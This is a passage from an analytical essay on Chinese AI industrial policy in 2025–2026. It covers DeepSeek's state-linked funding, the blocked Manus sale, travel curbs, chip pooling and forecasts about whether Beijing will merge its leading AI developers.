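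Lin argues that market forces have driven China's AI industry as much as the state has. He uses the Chinese term *neijuan*, or "involution", for competition in which everyone works harder and nobody gets ahead. Staff poaching and the events of May 2024 fit his argument well. His third example, the provinces, fits less well because provincial governments are part of the state. They may ignore Beijing's priorities, but they spend public money and answer to the Party, so the example partly shows a conflict between levels of the state rather than between the market and the state.

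Customers have gained a great deal from the price war, and the best models have improved at the same time, although the term "involution" also implies that the effort is wasted. The price war does not seem to have held back Chinese AI. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, and beat every American model that Artificial Analysis measured.

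Gul argues that China's strength is its many capable AI companies. One or two can fail and China will still be able to compete, and outsiders cannot easily predict which company will produce the next strong model. He expects different companies to do well in different areas, as ByteDance has with video. Moonshot's Terminal-Bench result is another example. Gul calls DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu "minor players on the map", which may be true of their size but not of their models.

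China had fewer strong firms at the top of the October index. Moonshot was 14 points ahead of DeepSeek and Zhipu, whose models also scored below Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. If Moonshot had failed that month, China would have lost much of its position in that comparison. But the announcement left out ByteDance's and Alibaba's closed models, and Qwen4-Max came out three weeks later, so the loss might have been brief.

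Most of the developers Gul discusses are also vulnerable because they have relied on Nvidia chips, whose sale Washington can restrict. Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips, so at least one capable developer might keep building models if the others lost access to Nvidia's.

### Arranged, tolerated or noticed late?

National leaders seem to have noticed DeepSeek rather late. Its cheap model started a price war in May 2024, but its founder, Liang Wenfeng, first appeared at a widely publicised meeting with the premier, Li Qiang, on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. Officials may have met him privately earlier, but no minister had given DeepSeek a title or a field to lead, as the science ministry had done with Baidu.

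*Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, treats open models as part of a national strategy that reinforces China's industrial dominance. *American Affairs* likewise suggests that the party-state has sincerely chosen to emphasise open-source models and practical uses over being first at the frontier. Beijing certainly likes the results. BOFIT describes the AI+ programme, which aims to bring AI into factories, hospitals, transport and public offices, all of which can use a cheap model that they are free to download.

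The companies had their own reasons for releasing model weights. A little-known developer could win users by doing so, and Alibaba changed its policy once it had a flagship model it could sell. If Beijing had ordered companies to release weights, Alibaba, the country's most prominent cloud company, would have had trouble publicly backing out.

The central government therefore seems to have tolerated the competition, while many local governments eagerly took part. Beijing also had little reason to object, because this price war, unlike the train makers' in Argentina, mostly benefits Chinese customers, and the losses fall largely on private shareholders. As public funds acquire more of the shares, more of the losses will fall on the public.

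## What Beijing has done since 2025 to steer and concentrate AI

Since the start of 2025, Beijing has put state money into DeepSeek, stopped an American company from buying a start-up with Chinese founders, restricted AI researchers' foreign travel and founded a state company to supply data. By early December 2026 it had not publicly ordered any of the leading model developers to merge.

A state can concentrate an industry without merging its companies. It can pool inputs, so that separate developers share a stock of chips, electricity or data, much as China Tower pools the phone companies' masts. It can also coordinate the developers, for instance by giving them different tasks or a common limit on what they sell abroad. The Hualong One venture coordinated two reactor makers abroad. A merger, such as CRRC, goes further by putting companies under one owner or one management.

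### State money in DeepSeek

In January 2025 the central government set up a national AI investment fund with about 60 billion yuan, mostly from the Big Fund, its investment fund for the chip industry. At the time, DeepSeek was refusing outside money. It dropped that policy in 2026 to pay for computing capacity and better employee benefits, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026).

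DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was the largest investor in the company's first funding round, which closed in June, despite speculation that the Big Fund would lead it. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reported that Liang put in around 20 billion yuan of his own money, out of about 50 billion, which would keep him in charge of the company's direction. The national AI fund got 0.28% of DeepSeek, according to Eastmoney's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026).

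The best public indication of the price came from Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker, which told the stock exchange in July that a fund it had invested in had paid 2.9 billion yuan for 0.8265% of DeepSeek. That implies a value of about 351 billion yuan for the whole company. At that price, the national AI fund's stake was worth about 1 billion yuan, less than 2% of the fund's capital. Several state banks also had indirect stakes through a national green development fund, according to Securities Times' *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026).

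DeepSeek's second round, later in the year, was twice the size and brought in more state money. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) puts the round at about 105.5 billion yuan and the company's value afterwards at 615.5 billion. China Mobile provided about 7.7% of this, or roughly 8 billion yuan, and China Telecom also invested. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* describes some of the investors as among the country's most powerful state-backed institutions.

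The registration records allow estimates of what some of the investors now own, assuming nobody sold shares between the rounds.

| Investor | Controlled by | Approximate share of DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| National AI fund | Central government | 0.2% |
| China Mobile | Central government, through SASAC | 1.3% |
| An entity under Citic Securities | State-controlled brokerage | 1.3% |
| CATL, a battery maker, and related funds | Private shareholders | 3% |
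| Tencent | Private shareholders | 4% |

So the phone company SASAC owns has a much larger stake than the fund created to invest in AI. Neither could outvote Liang. All the state and private investors who bought in through the two rounds' investment vehicles together hold only about a quarter of the company.

A small stake can still carry unusual rights. In 2021 a state-backed company took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained a seat on its board. There is no public evidence that the state's investors have similar rights at DeepSeek, though the company publishes little about itself.

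So far the money has mainly helped DeepSeek keep competing as an independent company. The state would have had more bargaining power to fold DeepSeek into Alibaba or Tencent if it had first let the company run short of computing power. The state may gain more influence when DeepSeek tries to sell shares to the public, because the company will need regulators' approval. In July it was preparing to list in Shanghai, according to AsiaOne.

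### The sale of Manus

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that needs little supervision to carry out tasks such as coding an app or researching a market. Its Chinese founders moved its headquarters to Singapore and closed its operations in China. In December 2025 Meta, the American owner of Facebook, announced that it was buying Manus for more than $2 billion.

China's commerce ministry announced an assessment of Meta's deal to buy the AI startup Manus on 8 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*. On 27 April the state planning agency prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. Its one-line statement did not name Meta, according to ABC News' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*.

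According to Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, the ban on Meta's takeover of Manus is probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in Chinese AI under security rules that took effect in 2021. Under these rules, a foreign investor with less than half the shares can count as controlling a company if it materially influences the company's staffing, finances or technology. The review has three stages, lasting 15, 30 and 60 working days, and officials can extend the last.

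The planning agency gave no reasons, so its motives can only be inferred. Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, suggests that officials worried about losing technology, data and engineers, and saw the move to Singapore as a way of avoiding Chinese regulation. They may also not have wanted other founders to follow Manus's example by moving their companies abroad and selling them.

Undoing the deal took months. Manus announced in August that it would become independent again, according to China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026). *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that in October Manus raised more than $500 million and was reopening its Beijing office. The immediate result was one more independent AI company hiring in Beijing.

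In the longer term, though, by closing off foreign buyers, Beijing may have made takeovers by the big domestic companies more likely without ordering any. A founder who cannot sell to an American company can still list the start-up or sell it to a Chinese one. But a struggling start-up may not be able to list, and the Chinese buyers with the most money include Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

The securities regulator has also been changing how companies sell shares abroad. Many Chinese technology firms used a "red chip" structure, in which a holding company registered outside mainland China owns the business and sells the shares. The regulator now favours "H-shares", which a mainland-registered company sells directly in Hong Kong. Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* reports that the change is starting to affect how investors structure deals.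 An H-share listing keeps the parent company under mainland law, which would make it harder for a founder to do what Manus did.

Washington, too, has restricted American investment in certain Chinese AI systems since January 2025, and Peng mentions a first fine, over a robotics deal, in October 2026. Because both governments discourage American investors, Chinese developers depend more on domestic ones, including the state.

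### Who may travel

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official approval to travel abroad (Bloomberg Law, *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms*, 2026). The limits cover founders and executives as well as researchers. Such controls had long applied to executives of state firms and to researchers in sensitive fields (Australian Institute of International Affairs, *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*).

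Two published sets of rules followed. Since 1 July, rules on outbound investment have restricted companies from sending technical staff across borders. Since 15 September, the authorities have been able to stop citizens from leaving the country if they break technology-export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. Someone who commits a crime abroad that endangers national security can face a travel ban of six months to three years after returning, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). The internet regulator said the rules were aimed at illegal activity, not ordinary travellers.

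*Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino* (2026), a short item in the Slovenian computing magazine *Monitor*, reports that the approval requirement now covers specialists' spouses and children, even for brief private trips. This would be a serious escalation, but the item is weak evidence for it.

The state now treats DeepSeek's researchers rather like managers of a state company when they want to go abroad, though the Party still cannot appoint the firm's chief executive. The reported limits on travel do not stop an engineer from leaving DeepSeek for ByteDance, and they may even increase poaching within China by making foreign employers less of an alternative. It is hard to measure whether the limits have kept any secrets in the country, and they could discourage Chinese researchers overseas from coming home.

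### Chips and computing power

The state has used its own spending to influence which chips developers use. Yu describes procurement mandates, tax breaks and informal guidance that push state-linked cloud services and data centres away from Nvidia and towards Chinese suppliers such as Huawei and Cambricon. In November 2025 Reuters reported that officials had told new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese chips. The policy guarantees Chinese chipmakers some customers, but Yu finds that imported chips still dominate the most demanding work.

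The industry ministry's plan of May 2025 aims to link public computing power across China under common standards by 2028. A developer in Hangzhou could then rent idle chips in Gansu about as easily as it now rents them from a local cloud provider. The plan would pool computing power loosely, because computing centres would keep their separate owners and developers would still choose what to train.

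There is less evidence that Beijing has divided chips among developers. The closest case involves imports. In January 2026 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had approved purchases of more than 400,000 Nvidia H200 chips by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, had given DeepSeek conditional approval and had left other companies waiting. The sequence of approvals can affect which company trains its next model first. Two months earlier, The Wall Street Journal had reported that officials were intervening in how SMIC, China's biggest contract chipmaker, distributed its output and giving priority to Huawei.

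Both reports describe officials rationing something scarce, but the companies were buying the H200s with their own money, and neither report describes a national stock of chips that the state distributes to laboratories under a plan.

Washington may be giving Beijing more reason to set up such a stock. Chinese laboratories had been renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, so they did not have to import them. In November 2026 the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that an American rule, which took effect on the 19th of that month, requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. According to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times, Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

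A shortage of chips favours pooling them. Suppose five developers have 20,000 chips each, and each wants to train a model that would take 100,000 chips 60 days. Working alone, each would need 300 days. If they instead pooled their chips and took turns, each model would take 60 days to train.

| Arrangement | First model ready | Last model ready | Separate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer uses its own chips | Day 300 | Day 300 | 5 |
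| Developers pool their chips and take turns | Day 60 | Day 300 | 5 |
| Developers merge and train one model | Day 60 | Day 60 | 1 |

If the five developers take turns using the chips, four finish sooner than they would have alone and the fifth finishes no later. A merger would free the chips for other work after day 60, but China would have one design instead of a possible five. If chips were plentiful, each developer could buy 100,000, and neither arrangement would help much.

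Real developers would gain less than this. They need some of their chips all the time to run small experiments and answer customers' questions. Their chips also come from different makers and are in different provinces, so they would be hard to use together on one model. Huawei's programming tools differ from Nvidia's, so engineers have to adapt software written for one before it runs well on the other.

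Someone would also have to set the order in which the five developers used the pooled chips. The last would spend 240 days without chips while its competitors released new models, and it might lose some customers. Whoever set the order would have considerable control over which companies survived, even though the five remained legally separate. That gives private companies a reason to resist a compulsory pool and officials who want more influence a reason to favor one.

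### A state company for data

On 20 October 2026 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang unveiled the plaque of China National Data Group, a central state-owned enterprise, in Xiong'an, a new city south of Beijing. Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) reported that the group would supply high-quality datasets for AI and described it as a "national team for data services". Its addition brings the number of central state-owned enterprises back to 100, as in July 2025.

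China Daily's *New data group to boost digital economy, AI* (2026) lists the group's founding investors as the State Council, Xiong'an's administrative committee, the three big phone companies and the two grid companies. The group's chairman used to be general manager of China Unicom, and its general manager was deputy head of the National Data Administration, the regulator founded in 2023. The regulator will write the basic rules on data, and the group will develop and sell the data. Beijing attempted a similar division between regulator and business in the arms industry in 1998, though the data group's general manager has come straight from the regulator.

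The group is the clearest case so far of Beijing pooling an input for AI. Zhang Xianghong, a government adviser on data, told China Daily that the group would break down "data silos" and give more companies access to valuable data. That could strengthen competition. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman studied police contracts that gave companies a lot of data, and a supplier that sold similar data to everyone would help companies without such contracts catch up.

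But getting the data may be difficult. China produced 52.26 zettabytes of data in 2025 (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes), according to an official survey cited by Xinhua, and businesses accounted for about 90% of the growth. The state can order its own departments to hand over records, but Alibaba and ByteDance have little reason to give rivals the data that improves their own products. An error in a single supplier's widely used dataset might also turn up in every model trained on it.

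### Complaints about duplication

In July 2025 Xi Jinping questioned at a national conference on cities whether every province had to develop industries in AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. The next month Zhang Kailin, an official at the planning agency, said that China would avoid disorderly competition in AI and that provinces should build on their own strengths. In November 2025 the agency warned of a possible bubble in humanoid robots. More than 150 Chinese companies were making them, many with very similar designs.

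These warnings are part of the "anti-involution" campaign against price wars and duplicated investment. The campaign has been more visible in solar panels, electric cars and food delivery than in language models. Regulators did not publicly stop DeepSeek's permanent price cut in May 2026, ten months after Xi's question. The competition law China revised in 2025 forbids online platforms to force merchants to sell below cost, but that ban does not cover a developer cutting the price of its own model.

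Xi was talking about provinces, so his question is weak evidence of a plan for companies. He could want 20 provinces to stop building data centres and still welcome six good AI laboratories. Empty provincial data centres also waste public money, while surplus models from private developers mostly do not.

Beijing has also encouraged some of the duplication it criticises. Yu notes that the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, includes AI among the favoured sectors in which provinces compete to invest. Ambitious provincial leaders may reasonably see even a mediocre AI programme as safer than having none.

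The Party's recommendations for that plan, adopted in October 2025, call for improving the "new whole-nation system", in which the state directs money, institutes and companies towards a shared technical goal. The recommendations apply this system to chips, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. A separate passage covers AI models and calls for new research, a better supply of computing power, algorithms and data, and wide use of AI across the economy.

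The list of whole-nation fields is open-ended, so officials could add AI models, but it currently covers AI's inputs more directly than its developers. Likewise, the government has since intervened more in chips and data than in the design of models.

Official statements in favour of private companies are at least as prominent. In February 2025 Xi met private entrepreneurs, including Liang Wenfeng and the founders of Alibaba and Tencent, and told them that the Party's basic policy towards private business would not change. A law in force since 20 May 2025 promises private firms fair competition and supports capable ones in leading major national technology projects. Such promises are easy to make, and the law would not stop Beijing from pressing two private companies to merge. But officials who planned to merge the laboratories soon would have had little reason to give Liang so much publicity.

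### Coordination and mergers

The best evidence of coordination is that Chinese authorities met leading technology companies in June and early July 2026 to discuss limiting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones. Three people familiar with the talks described them to Reuters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). A common limit would stop any developer from gaining foreign customers by being more open than the others.

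The talks may be another reason Alibaba decided in November not to release the weights of Qwen4-Max, though it also had an obvious commercial motive. Tencent released an open-weight preview of Hy4 in August, after the talks had begun, so there was evidently no blanket ban on open weights at that point. Officials may, however, have treated the strongest models differently.

Beijing's measures since 2025 fall far short of telling each laboratory what to work on. The science ministry assigned fields to its AI national team in 2017, but there is no public sign of a similar division among today's model developers. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu all sell general-purpose models that can write code and answer questions.

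No order to merge model developers had become public by early December 2026. The state would not have enough shares to force a merger by vote, at least at DeepSeek. Officials could press companies in private, and the public might not hear of it until late. This happened with the train makers, whose talks became known only a few months before they announced their merger.

The developers' new ownership ties look voluntary. Tencent now owns about 4% of DeepSeek, and Meituan joined the second round. Shared ownership can weaken competition, as it may have done with the two aviation groups' joint export company, but a 4% stake is too small to matter much. If cutting prices earned Tencent 100 million yuan and cost DeepSeek 200 million, Tencent would lose only 8 million through its shares and still gain 92 million overall.

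## Would Beijing merge its frontier AI developers?

In April 2025 a group of forecasters predicted that China would begin merging its leading AI developers in the middle of 2026. By early December no such merger had become public. Mergers could still happen later than predicted. One China analyst thinks the most likely outcome is that Beijing will partly absorb a leading developer and keep its best model secret.

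### Two forecasts from America

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story about the arrival of superhuman AI. Its leading Chinese developer, DeepCent, is a fictional stand-in for DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and others. By mid-2026 DeepCent is short of chips and about six months behind the best American company. Party hawks warn that China is losing the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work as well as people. China's leader has always distrusted software companies, but he gives in and starts to nationalise AI research.

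The merger in the story is gradual. At first the companies share only ideas, because they are busy finishing their own projects. By the end of 2026 they share models and divide tasks between their data centres, so one site might train a new model while another runs experiments. After about a year the best researchers all belong to a collective under DeepCent. The state builds them a "Centralized Development Zone" at the Tianwan nuclear power station, with a giant data centre and secure housing.

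| Forecast for 2026 | Public evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Best Chinese developer about six months behind | About seven months behind, by an Epoch AI estimate |
| State mechanism for AI companies to share information | Talks on limiting foreign access to models, but no known sharing scheme |
| Almost half of China's AI computing power working for one collective | Separate companies training separate models |
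| More than 80% of new AI chips going to one zone | Officials reportedly approving imports for several competing companies |

The forecasters were nearly right about the gap but apparently wrong about how Beijing would respond, though they may only have had the date wrong. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, events expected 15 months after publication would take about 23 months, which moves the start of the merger from July 2026 to around March 2027. But the 65% comes from measures of AI progress, and political decisions may not be delayed by the same proportion.

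Outsiders were sceptical of the merger before it was due. In March 2026 traders on a small Manifold prediction market, *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, put the chance that the Party would nationalise AI research by late 2026 at 9%. A month later FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) called China's part in the story "noticeably absent" from real events, though it allowed that the public might not know what China was doing. The merger was forecast for the middle of the year, so its absence in April did not count against the forecast.

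Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a vaguer forecast in 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he told Americans to assume they would face "a full-throated Chinese AGI effort". He thought China could compete by building power stations and data centres faster than the United States, making large numbers of slightly outdated chips, and stealing American algorithms or finished models. He gave no date and did not predict that China would merge its companies, since an all-out national effort could also fund several separate developers.

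Private companies have so far paid for most of China's AI development, although Beijing funds much else, including power stations and chip factories. Stan (2026), in *China's AI financing gap*, puts AI spending by China's technology giants at $139 billion. The national AI fund's 60 billion yuan, roughly $8 billion, is about 6% of that, and the fund will presumably spend it over several years.

Aschenbrenner also expected open models to fade and secret algorithms to give American companies a lasting advantage. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) calls this his clearest mistake, because models from DeepSeek and Alibaba were only three to six months behind the best closed ones. China came fairly close to the frontier without the mobilisation he thought would get it there, so Beijing had less reason to mobilise.

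### What China specialists expect

Some specialists see more central control. Johnson's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) describes AGI as a top-priority project within a Party planning system that is becoming more centralised. Johnson thinks success would let China close the gap with American companies and tie AGI to the party-state's rules. One of his examples is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with money from the city and the science ministry.

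But a new institute adds a competitor for researchers and funding. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes another, a project in which Huawei and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences are trying to reach AGI through "embodiment", letting AI learn by acting in its surroundings. If language models turn out to be a dead end, China will have another approach under way. Nelson recommended this kind of insurance, and Beijing would lose some of it by putting everyone on one project. Beijing can therefore plan more centrally and still have many developers.

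The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, from mid-2026, argues that Beijing already has so much power over private developers that it has little need to own them. A takeover could also drive away the researchers who make a laboratory worth taking. The article nonetheless lists five things that might lead Beijing to take harder measures:

- an indispensable developer that resists the state's guidance
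- a serious safety or political incident
- a war or an acute crisis, including sanctions that threaten the supply of computing power
- evidence that American developers have reached a dangerous capability while China depends on private companies with other priorities
- loss of control over computing power, for instance because developers rely on data centres abroad

Some of the events on this list had arguably happened by December. Chinese developers had been renting chips abroad, and in November Washington restricted the practice. In April Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company let only about 40 organisations use it. Beijing responded with meetings, travel rules and investment controls. Either these events were too mild to count, or it would take more than the list suggests for Beijing to seize a company.

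The article predicts that even in a crisis Beijing would begin with tighter licensing, control over computing power and direct instructions. It could make a developer serve the state "without changing the nameplate on the door". That would be the reverse of the 1980s, when Beijing changed names in the aircraft industry but left most of the work as it was.

Four analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk made numerical forecasts in July 2026. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes three possible outcomes if Zhipu built a model as capable as Mythos. Zhipu might release it as usual. The government and trusted companies might get it first, and the public much later. Or the state might keep the full model for itself, make Zhipu its national champion and release a weakened version to the public.

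| Analyst | Ordinary release | Government first | Secret model and state champion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene | 30% | 25% | 45% |

The average for the secret model is 22.5%, largely because of Irene Zhang, who points to China's history of secret strategic projects, including its nuclear weapons, and argues that a model is easier to hide than a mine or a factory. Nobody outside China knows with much confidence how many AI chips the country has or what they are used for. The sceptics doubt that officials think they could build better models themselves. Jordan thinks Xi learned from his earlier crackdown on technology companies that the state cannot be relied on for breakthroughs. Lily makes a similar point about the private sector's success. Aqib was impressed that Moonshot could release Kimi K3, a powerful open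 model, without trouble.

A full merger should be less likely than the secret model scenario, in which Zhipu's competitors hand over much of their computing power but remain separate companies and keep working on their own models.

Other writers think Beijing wants to keep a broad field of developers. The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty?* argues that the state invested in DeepSeek to coordinate its products with the rest of the supply chain, and calls it naive to see the investment as simple support for a champion. The Asset's *China, US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different* makes a version of this argument, comparing the government to the owner of a digital platform who attracts companies with subsidies, sets rules for how they deal with one another and makes it hard for them to leave. The ban on Manus's sale fits that description well. Platform owners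 also usually want more than one seller, which suggests that Beijing would want more than one developer.

These specialists partly disagree about how Beijing responds when it feels behind. In *AI 2027*, a widening gap persuades China's leader to centralise. But Carnegie Endowment's *China’s AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) finds that officials loosened restrictions on AI between 2022 and early 2025, when they were worried about growth and trying to catch up. If that pattern holds, officials would respond to a widening gap by giving companies more freedom. The pattern may soon be tested, since Ahmed (2026) warns of a gap of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. However, the earlier loosening mostly concerned rules, and loosening them further will not increase the supply of chips.

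### How far AI resembles the aircraft industry

The government merged AVIC I and AVIC II within a year of the first rumours. The table compares its position then with its position in AI now.

| | Aircraft in 2008 | AI in 2026 | Effect on the chance of a merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | State owned both groups | Founders and other private shareholders own most developers | Much lower |
| Customers | One military buyer for combat aircraft | Many companies and hundreds of millions of people | Lower |
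| Technical position | Far behind in airliners and engines | Months behind | Lower |
| Comparing products | Hard, because the groups made different things | Easy, because models can take the same tests | Slightly lower |
| Foreign competition | Boeing, Airbus and Russian fighter makers | American developers, absent from China but ahead abroad | Higher |
| Chips | No comparable shortage | Scarce | Higher |
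| Researchers | Mostly tied to one institute | Few, and free to change employer within China | Lower |

**Ownership** is the largest difference. WireScreen (2026), a company that traces Chinese corporate ownership, found in August that Liang Wenfeng had an 81.6% interest in DeepSeek. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, held 51.8% of its Beijing company, and MiniMax's founder controlled it through shares with extra votes. DeepSeek's second funding round has since diluted Liang's stake, but it also valued the company at ten times the capital of the national AI fund. The state did not have to buy AVIC because it already owned it.

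Officials who wanted fewer developers could merge them more easily by pressing Tencent and Alibaba to buy the start-ups they already partly own. WireScreen reports that Tencent has invested in all five of the start-ups known as AI tigers and Alibaba in three, and that Alibaba is MiniMax's largest outside shareholder, with 12.6%. Liang and Yang would still have to agree to sell.

**Customers** matter because they have to deal with the monopoly that a merger creates. When the state merged AVIC, the air force kept its influence over the fighter institutes and could still request competing designs. Chatbot users have no such influence, and Beijing has generally kept competitors in industries that sell to the Chinese public, such as telephones and oil. This would change if the security services became the AI developers' most important customer. So far, the Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese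 AI developers are deeply involved in the military industry, in contrast to Anthropic and OpenAI.

A country that is far behind has a better idea of what to build than one close to the leaders. AVIC's planners knew what a successful airliner looked like, so they could put their money into one design. AI developers a few months behind the leaders can still copy a good deal, but they have to guess which untested methods will work, and several teams will make different guesses. The distinction is not absolute, since China was also catching up when the J-10 contest produced an unconventional winner. If China falls further behind in AI, concentrating on one known target will look more attractive.

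**Comparable products** make competition more useful to the state. Officials can give DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models the same questions and see which does better, whereas SASAC learned very little from comparing AVIC I's fighters with AVIC II's minicars. But planners also call directly competing products duplicates, and SASAC already wants to consolidate state firms whose products are nearly identical.

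**Foreign competition** could give Beijing a reason to merge its AI developers, as it did in aviation. Beijing wanted a company large enough to compete with Boeing, and it could want one large enough to compete with OpenAI. It might also want to stop Chinese developers from undercutting each other abroad, as the train makers CNR and CSR did, but that motive is fairly weak while many foreigners download Chinese models for free. At home, a single developer would face less competition than AVIC ever did, because American chatbots are not available as substitutes.

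Chip scarcity is the best argument for a merger. "We simply can't afford to train the largest models," Liang said, according to Stan. A merged company could train a larger model than any of its parts could alone. Even so, *AI 2027* gives DeepCent only half of its American rival's computing power in early 2027, after months of centralising. China could get most of the benefit of a merger by pooling chips among separate companies, so a shortage makes a merger more likely but a shared pool more likely still.

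The need for leading researchers complicates both options. An aircraft designer in Shenyang in 2008 had few other places to design fighters, but a DeepSeek engineer who dislikes a merger can join an electric-car company, start a company or put in less effort. The travel rules close off foreign employers but cannot make the engineer work hard. Scarcity could also push the state toward consolidation, because a government project would have to take its leading researchers from existing companies. For this reason, Zhang imagines the internet regulator absorbing part of Zhipu rather than building a laboratory from scratch.

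Private ownership would make a merger of the main AI developers expensive and slow. The chip shortage is the one pressure that could plausibly make a merger seem worthwhile, but the shortage has a cheaper remedy. A forced merger therefore looks considerably less likely than AVIC's merger did in 2007.

### One company, one programme or one secret

Consolidation could take forms with very different effects on competition.

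**One company** would follow the example of AVIC and CRRC. Its model-building teams would probably keep competing, as Chengdu and Shenyang did under every parent company they had. They would compete for chips, the next flagship model and the approval of the company's head. The head could order a team to stop, with the support of the company's Party committee and the Central Organisation Department. AVIC's leaders had the same power over the fighter institutes but seem to have seldom used it to end the rivalry.

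Rivalry inside a merged AI company might not last as long as the rivalry between the fighter institutes, though. Shenyang survived losing the J-10 because it had other fighters to build. A model-building team that loses its chips has very little to do, and its best people will leave within months. The company also wouldn't have an outside customer like the air force with an interest in keeping two teams alive. A merger might therefore come closer to ending the rivalry than AVIC did, mostly because people would leave.

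**A joint programme** would keep the companies separate but have them share some of the work. The early stage of the merger in *AI 2027* is like this, and the J-10 programme eventually drew in factories and institutes from around the country. Smaller versions already exist in AI. In October, DeepSeek and Huawei agreed to develop software together, according to *Deepseek and Huawei partner to develop AI software* (Rao, 2026). *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026) reports that on 1 December DeepSeek released the system it uses to run models on Huawei's chips, so any competitor can now use it.

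In a joint programme the companies would compete for the most interesting tasks and the largest share of chips, as well as for customers, and would have reason to keep their best ideas from one another. A programme office could discipline a company by withholding chips, but Alibaba or ByteDance could carry on with its own. To end the rivalry, the central leadership would have to order the companies to stop competing, and regulators would have to check that they obeyed. AVIC's head office could not get its factories to co-operate even though it owned them.

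**A secret military project** could operate beside the commercial firms without most of them noticing. In ChinaTalk's scenario, the security ministry and the military's cyber force test Zhipu's new model, and the state keeps it. Researchers on the secret project must pass vetting and surrender their passports. The other developers keep selling chatbots, but with less computing power than before.

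Aviation offers some evidence that China could keep such a project quiet. The J-20 surprised at least one well-informed outsider, and the public still knows little about how the air force chose it. An AI project might be easier to hide, because a model, unlike a fighter, never has to leave the place where it was built.

The commercial firms would still compete for users, and with the secret project for researchers and chips. Within the state, the security ministry and the military might compete for control of the model. Only the top leadership could settle that dispute, and civilian regulators might not know enough about the project to object to anything it did. A joint programme and a secret project both seem more likely than a single company, because Beijing could start either one under its existing powers, without buying out Liang.

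### Would a merged developer hurry less?

One argument for a merger is that it might make AI safer. Five developers competing for customers have reason to cut their safety tests short. In June, Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026) reported that DeepSeek wanted to at least double every department, and that researchers thought the fierce rivalry could have downsides. If one authority controlled all the leading teams, it could order a delay without worrying that another Chinese developer would release first.

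China's bureaucracy might delay the release of frontier AI models. In ChinaTalk's government-first scenario, officials must decide when a model that can break into computer systems is safe to release. Anyone who approves it may be blamed for a disaster, and nobody gets much credit for slightly faster growth, so they keep evaluating it. A merged developer would face the same officials, who would have no domestic rival's progress to cite as a reason to hurry.

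But ChinaTalk's delay ends when American models pull further ahead, and a merger in China would not remove that pressure. A merged developer would lose no Chinese customers by running a thorough safety test. However, if China were seven months behind, the test took three months and the Americans did not pause, China would finish ten months behind. A leader who merged the developers to catch up would find that hard to accept.

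Aschenbrenner wants the United States to be far enough ahead that it can give up some of its lead for safety, perhaps by pausing for six months at a critical point. A country that is behind has no lead to give up. He also thinks China might overtake the United States by being less cautious. He offers little evidence about Chinese attitudes to safety, and in July Xi called publicly for AI to remain under human control, but any country in second place would have the incentive Aschenbrenner describes to catch up by taking less care.

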